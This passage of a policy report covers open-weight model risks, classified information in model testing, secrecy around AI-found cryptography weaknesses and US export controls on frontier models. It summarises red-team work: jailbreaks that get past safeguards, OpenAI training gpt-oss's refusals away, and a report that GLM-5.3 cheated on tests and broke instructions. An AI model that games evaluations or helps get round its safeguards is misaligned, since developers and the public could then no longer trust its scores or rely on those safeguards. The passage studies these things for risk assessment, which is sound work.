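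In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) and stated no malicious purpose. Its training seems to have taught it to refuse based on the stated purpose more than on the danger of the task.

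Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never got past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its result is consistent with the other two results.

Some closed models are less well guarded than Claude. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many different requests when it tested xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak for a strong closed model gains less from an open model. But xAI and Google can fix a jailbreak for all their users at once, while Z.ai can't do that for people who have downloaded its weights.

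### Marginal risk

A model that helps someone do harm adds little danger if they could do the same harm just as easily without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. One of their worked examples from early 2024 is automated vulnerability detection, in which a program searches software for security flaws.

1. **Identify the threat**, including who would misuse the model and with what resources. In this case, lone hackers, small groups or states would use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
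2. **Establish the existing risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Establish the existing defences.** Defenders can run the same tools first, companies pay people who report flaws, and layers of security limit what an attacker gains from any single flaw.
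4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this. Nor were closed models clearly safer, because a developer watching its users can't easily tell an attacker searching for flaws from a defender doing the same.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could adapt.** Language models had already helped a popular fuzzing tool cover more code, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
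6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The assessment assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that stronger models wouldn't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They concluded the opposite about their other example, fake sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image models could produce pictures of a specific person, ran on a phone or laptop, and had already caused documented harm. So the framework doesn't always favour release. When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six.

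They acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. It can also understate risk if each developer compares its new model only with the best open model already available, because each release may add only a little risk while the total rises a lot. The framework allows other baselines, such as the same model offered only as a service, and a careful assessor would use more than one.

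The US government took a similar approach. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights ordered by the president. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, and recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act on it.

### The case for holding back the most capable models

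In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published a few months before Kapoor and colleagues' paper, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accepted that open release had done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they argued that some highly capable models in the near future might pose risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not release those models openly, at least at first.

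Seger and colleagues also doubted that the usual security argument for open source applies to AI. When volunteers find a bug in open-source software, its developers can usually patch it. A dangerous ability in a model is harder to remove, and people who want to use it won't install the fix. They recommended pursuing the benefits of openness in other ways where possible, for example by giving researchers controlled access.

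Kapoor and colleagues objected that the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues neither established the existing risk of cyberattacks nor gave evidence of marginal risk. That criticism of its evidence was fair, but the paper was mostly concerned with models that didn't exist yet, for which nobody could have had such evidence. The main question is what a developer should do about a new ability before there is evidence of its risk. A developer that releases the weights can't correct the mistake if the release proves harmful, while one that waits unnecessarily deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool for some months.

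### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

A developer can gather some of that evidence before release by trying to misuse its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that recent open releases had reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is of little use for judging what an attacker could do after training the refusals away. The researchers took the role of an attacker who had expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's best methods, they trained the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

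Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. In biology, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one in-house test and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the altered model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was also worse than o3 at hacking.

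Wallace and colleagues also compared the version of gpt-oss meant for release, without web browsing, to other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was freely available, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This was a much better test than counting refusals. One of its shortcuts, not giving the rival open models the same extra training, probably made the altered gpt-oss look worse by comparison. But OpenAI ran most of the tests on a model it wanted to release, and the tests measure only what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. The weights will still be available when methods improve. The baseline problem also applies, because gpt-oss would have looked equally safe beside rival models that were too dangerous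 to publish.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If attackers can train away a model's refusals, a developer might do better to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. OpenAI tried a mild version of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets to about half their usual share of the pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. The two performed about the same in biology, so the remaining data was apparently enough for gpt-oss to learn the subject.

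In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and for some of them used automatic filters to remove text on topics relevant to biological weapons. They measured how well each model answered questions chosen as a stand-in for such knowledge, and whether further training could restore it. The filtered models resisted acquiring this knowledge through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of models whose protections were trained in after pretraining. The filtering did not measurably harm unrelated abilities.

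The main limit they found is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Their models were also small. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and a model that size may work out more of what the filters removed. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues imagined could also use far more than 300 million tokens.

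Filtering seems most promising when the danger comes from specialised facts that most users never need. It seems less likely to work for hacking, because a model that can find and fix bugs in software has most of the skills it needs to exploit them.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

As long as open models lag behind closed ones, defenders get some warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this lag as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Researchers usually measure the lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open model's score.

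Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's findings, includes several such estimates. One uses an index that combines many tests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on it after its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, in November 2025, with a score of 153.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

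| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
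| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that estimates of the lag based on public tests are too short. Developers can train for tests they have seen, deliberately or not, and GLM-5.2 similarly fell short of its reputation on CAISI's private programming test. The estimates also disagree on the trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, while Epoch AI's figure for general ability rose slightly, and its later figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's recent range.

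A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported equaled 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

### Chinese open models and software flaws

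CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out. AISI tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. A run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real one would be harder to break into. In a test by the security company Semgrep, described in *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 when both received only a prompt. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% to Opus 4.8's 38% when CAISI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

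Open models improved quickly on that test over the summer. CAISI scored Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 32%. Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, up from the 24% it reported for GLM-5.2. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives some reason for caution about GLM-5.3's scores. The security company Irregular found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks but broke the instructions in other tests.

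Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 risky enough to delay publishing its weights for two weeks. It announced the model on 14 August, gave selected security partners access while it strengthened the safeguards, and published the weights on 28 August. Two weeks is very short compared with the months many organisations take to update their software. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

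Supporters of the release can point to the flaws that Z.ai's models have already found. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's count of 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, many of whom could not otherwise afford such work. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In their July statement, the 32 companies and groups concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

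Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports that worry. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before users receive the update, and a published fix can reveal the flaw. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A closed model of similar ability could presumably do the same, but an attacker would have to get past its safeguards and avoid its developer's monitoring.

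Kapoor and colleagues' six steps have held up better than their 2024 conclusion about vulnerability detection. Existing defences are much the same, but the assumption that stronger models wouldn't shift the balance between attack and defence now looks doubtful. Their assumption about access has partly held. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano and colleagues describe this early access as a head start. But Hugging Face couldn't get help from closed models when it needed it, which supports the case for open models.

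Seger and colleagues were right that open models would soon have dangerous abilities. It is less clear that the harm outweighs the benefits. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, but such agents can also run on closed models, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed.

Few of the main participants want to ban open weights outright. Anthropic did not sign the July statement, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that it opposes a blanket ban, as Nvidia does. The narrower disagreement is over models like GLM-5.3. Papadatos says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", while the signatories of the July statement think withholding them would leave defenders worse off.

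## Classified information in models, tests and findings

The law may bar a developer from showing outsiders everything it knows about a model, even if it wants to. The strictest such laws protect government secrets. They affect few commercial models directly, but they cover some of the most dangerous knowledge a model could have, so they limit who can test for it.

### Company labels and government classification

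In a company, "data classification" means sorting files by how much harm a leak would do. A typical scheme has four labels: public, internal, confidential and restricted. A press release is public, a staff handbook is internal, a customer contract is confidential, and the weights of an unreleased model are usually restricted. These labels are company policy, so managers can change a label, or show a restricted file to an auditor, as long as no contract or law protects the contents.

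Government classification is law, and a company can't waive it. The main American rules are in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify information under the order only on four conditions:

1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone produce it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects, which include weapons, intelligence, cryptology and the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security.
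4. The official expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage.

Information is classified as Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be expected to be serious, and Top Secret if it could be expected to be exceptionally grave. An auditor who is told that a file is "confidential" should ask whether the government or the company applied the label, because a company can remove only its own.

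To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which means they need that particular information for an official task. The government grants clearances after a background check, and each one covers secrets up to a certain level. Even an auditor with a Top Secret clearance can't inspect a classified model unless the agency that holds it agrees that the audit serves a government purpose, so the agency has a lot of control over who inspects it.

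The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. It also forbids them from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. People with authorised access may challenge a classification they think is improper, but outsiders who have never seen the information will struggle to show that it is.

### Nuclear weapons information and the *Progressive* case

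The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has a separate rule for nuclear secrets. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. A new fact that fits this definition is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide that it is secret, so lawyers call such information "born secret". The definition has no exception for information that people work out without access to government files.

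The government tested this rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced it together from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government asked a federal judge to stop publication, and in March the judge granted a preliminary injunction. Part of the case took place in closed hearings. The magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances to attend, but could not tell their clients what they heard.

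In September, while an appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin printed another amateur researcher's letter, which contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. The appeals court never ruled, so it remains unclear whether the government can constitutionally restrict nuclear information that private people work out for themselves.

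### Public facts that a model combines

A language model might do in seconds what took Morland much longer, because its training data contains far more public documents than a journalist could read. Executive Order 13526 addresses this kind of risk by letting officials classify a collection of harmless facts if the collection reveals a connection that the separate facts don't and that meets the usual standards for classification.

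But the government must own, control or have produced the collection, and a chatbot's answer to a private user normally doesn't meet that condition. So on most subjects, anyone may legally test whether a model can assemble something sensitive from public facts, and publish the result.

Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act has no such condition. Suppose an outside tester without a clearance gets a model to describe a bomb design. The tester probably can't tell whether the design would work, and if it would, publishing the transcript could be a crime. Officials can't easily help, because telling the tester which parts are right would give away the secret. In practice, only cleared experts can judge such an answer, and they can tell the public little more than their general conclusion.

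### Models trained on classified data

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, so a model trained on secret documents could leak them. The 2009 order requires anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information to carry the markings over to the new document. It doesn't mention AI, but an agency would probably apply the same rule to the model's weights and classify them at the level of the most secret document in the training set. Only people with clearance and a need to know could then inspect the model. The agency could still tell the public which commercial model it started from and, in general terms, how it tested the trained model.

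Outside tests of the commercial version would be a poor guide to the adapted one, because fine-tuning can change what a model refuses to do. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies, and said they refused less often when working with classified material. People without access to those models can't measure the difference. A developer could partly solve this by fine-tuning the same commercial model on similar unclassified documents and letting outsiders test that version.

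An agency can also run an ordinary model on a classified network without training it on classified data. The prompts and answers are then secret, but outsiders can still test the same model elsewhere. They can learn how the model behaves in general, but not what the agency uses it for or how often it makes mistakes in that work.

### Tests with classified questions

A test of dangerous nuclear knowledge needs an answer key, which would be a list of nuclear secrets. Tests of hacking ability can have a similar problem if they use software flaws that only the government knows about.

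The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also sets up a voluntary framework for testing such models before release, but the government has not published the framework.

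Developers can't train their models on the questions in a classified test, and the same is true of CAISI's private programming test. But outside researchers can't check a classified test for faulty questions or repeat it. The government could announce that a model had crossed a threshold without the public knowing what the threshold was.

### The nuclear classifier

The best-documented example of a government testing what a company could not is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, and that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA staff knew which answers would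 really help someone build a weapon, which Anthropic could not have checked by itself.

After a year of this testing, the two began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it without either side giving up its secrets:

1. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, and kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
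2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts based on examples from NNSA, so that it didn't have to hand over users' real conversations.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the scores matched the right labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

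These results are weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test included few harmless prompts. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. If the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

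When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

NNSA's involvement makes the result more credible than a company's test of its own filter. But the published figures show roughly how well the classifier spots someone asking for help with a nuclear weapon. Anthropic's account includes no results from the year of red-teaming, so the public doesn't know how much help Claude could have given such a person.

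### Discoveries that become secret

NNSA already knew the secrets it was testing for, but the rules are less clear when a company discovers something dangerous with its own model. Under Executive Order 13526, a private discovery normally isn't classifiable, because the government neither produced nor controls it. Government contractors who produce information that they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. When any company reports a discovery to an agency, the agency can classify its own analysis of the discovery.

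Companies can also just publish their findings. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* detailed two attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep data private online. One seriously weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other improves on earlier attacks on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

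*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

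Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. But they withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported the weaknesses. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer.

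The statement doesn't mention whether the government has classified any of this. If it has, anyone who publishes the details could go to prison. Otherwise, the companies are keeping the details secret under their own policies, which they could change at any time. The order's protection for basic research probably wouldn't prevent classification, since mathematics that weakens widely used codes is clearly related to national security.

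### Whether to withhold the cryptography findings

Secrecy gives defenders time to replace their encryption. Banks, governments and software companies may need years to do this, and Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems only in the first half of 2027. Until then, publishing a method for breaking the old encryption would give attackers instructions, and could also expose old messages. In its advisory of 2 December, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Even naming the affected algorithm would show attackers, who have their own AI models, where to look.

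But people who haven't seen the research can't tell how serious the weaknesses are. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the weaknesses break the affected algorithms or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. People speculated, and some feared that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin fell sharply, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report, and a US official told people not to hoard food.

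The secrecy also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer whom Tsai quotes, inferred from the NSA's advice that a common type of encryption based on elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the older RSA method might be good enough for now. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, told people to assume both were affected. An organisation that uses RSA can't tell from these statements how much time it has.

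British officials have confirmed that the discovery is real and that there is no immediate threat. Their statements and Prince's make it unlikely that the companies invented or greatly exaggerated the discovery. But readers don't know how much evidence the officials or Prince saw, and neither has published anything an independent cryptographer could check.

How much the companies could prove without revealing the method depends on what they found. Matthew Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company with a full attack wouldn't need to share the code. Independent cryptographers could create a new key pair and publish the public key, and the company could prove its claim by finding the secret key. This would reveal which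 algorithm was weak, but not how to attack it. A company couldn't demonstrate an attack this way if it made the calculation easier but still infeasible. Green notes that a computer-checked proof can help in those cases, but that human experts often still have to check whether it proves the right thing.

Google tried another method in March 2026, when it announced that a quantum computer could break a form of elliptic-curve encryption with far fewer resources than experts had estimated. It kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which is meant to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that other researchers soon found a flaw that let them "prove" false claims, including that the attack didn't need a type of logical operation that it in fact requires. Google corrected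 the proof in April, but by then the algorithm was no longer secret, having stayed hidden for only a few days.

If secrets of this kind don't last long, withholding the method may delay adversaries only briefly. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, for the point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They use this point to defend doing the research, but it also means they have less to gain by hiding the results.

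The case for withholding the method for now is strong, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms was weaker from the start, and it weakened further as experts began to guess them. A publication date would help. People who find software flaws often give the maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing, but Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date. Without one, the NSA may have reason to prefer a longer silence than defenders need, because a weakness that threatens American systems could also help it read foreign messages.

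### Secrecy before the discovery

The dispute has since spread from the findings to the research. The Jerusalem Post's *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency disputes such accounts. According to the Reuters story, the NSA is also considering restrictions under which people in the AI industry would need a clearance for sensitive cryptography research and the agency would see significant findings first, though it isn't clear whether these would be formal requirements. A clearance requirement would resemble the one for nuclear weapons, since secrecy would apply before anyone had found anything. It would also exclude most foreign researchers.

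On 8 December Anthropic also barred all its customers from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. It expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but concedes that it may block some legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, argues that limits like these could do lasting damage to public research. Grubbs is an academic cryptographer with an obvious stake in the matter, but the limits also affect anyone who wants the December claims checked. Independent cryptographers who can't see the findings could still try to rediscover them, but the limits deny them one of the best tools for doing so.

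## Export controls

Most of what an AI company knows is unclassified, but American law can still restrict which foreigners may see it. This affects inspection because many of the people who test American models, including those at the UK AI Security Institute, aren't American.

### How the American rules work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and know-how that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military, from machine tools to encryption software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations. *Part 734* of the EAR contains the basic definitions.

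An "item" can be a physical good, software or technology. "Technology" means information, such as a blueprint, that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. With some exclusions, the regulations apply to every item in the United States and every American-made item abroad. Whether an item needs a licence depends on its entry on BIS's list of sensitive items, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Items without an entry are labelled EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a licence.

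An export usually means sending an item out of the country, by ship or over the internet. A company also exports technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) when it releases it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. A release can be a conversation, a document, or "visual or other inspection by a foreign person", as long as it reveals the technology or the code. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

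For example, if a Canadian engineer visits a company in San Francisco and reads its source code, the company has exported the code to Canada. If the engineer only runs the finished program, the company has not exported it, because the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form a computer executes.

The regulations don't apply to published information or software, meaning anything the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. Manuscripts and datasets are also excluded if an author sends them to journal editors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending to make them public. The results of fundamental research are excluded too, but only while the researchers are free to publish them. Once a company decides to keep its results proprietary, the regulations apply to them again.

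BIS makes two exceptions. Some encryption software stays under the regulations even after publication, and so do files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun.

### Encryption code as speech

The exception for encryption software is left over from a dispute in the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption programs as munitions. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contained printed source code, but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government.

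Other courts were more sympathetic. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. The panel held that requiring Bernstein to get a licence before publishing was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

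These cases are a weaker precedent than people often suppose. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before that happened. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects code, but did not hold that the government can't regulate it. The Supreme Court never considered the question. Part 734 still contains the distinction that Karn challenged. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, but the same code in electronic form is outside them only if the publisher meets extra conditions.

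Model weights fit this precedent less well than source code does, because nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code. In this respect, weights are more like object code. But researchers exchange weights and learn from them, and a scientist might publish them for the same reason Bernstein wanted to publish his program. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

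### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly concerned chips, created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training Olmo 3, which has 32 billion weights, on about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data therefore took roughly 10^24 operations, about 1% of the threshold.

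The rule exempted any model with published weights, however powerful. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since controlling those would achieve little. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rule left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

The rule never had any practical effect on weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. But the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that Congress had a right to review, but BIS had not sent it to Congress.

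BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in the Federal Register on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control list therefore no longer has an entry written for model weights.

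### The letter of 12 June 2026

On the evening of Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to export its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, or to let any foreign person use either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

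*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the two sides' conflicting accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that turned Fable into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which were also present in other public models. The public couldn't test either account on Fable itself because the model was no longer available.

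Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. BIS has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

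Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the regulations, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

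Both grounds have problems. The second concerns a short list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. A risk that Russian spies would get the model could justify blocking Russian users, and perhaps users who can't prove where they are. It is hard to see how that risk justifies blocking a Canadian employee whom Anthropic knows well.

On the first ground, the Act describes a process for identifying emerging technologies through consultation between agencies and public notice. Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed this process and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had conducted no review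 and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

Commerce began to ease the controls after two weeks. On 26 June it dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the new letter, which mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details. Fable 5 stayed blocked until the end of June, when Commerce lifted the block. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, though S&P Global described the outcome as only a partial reversal.

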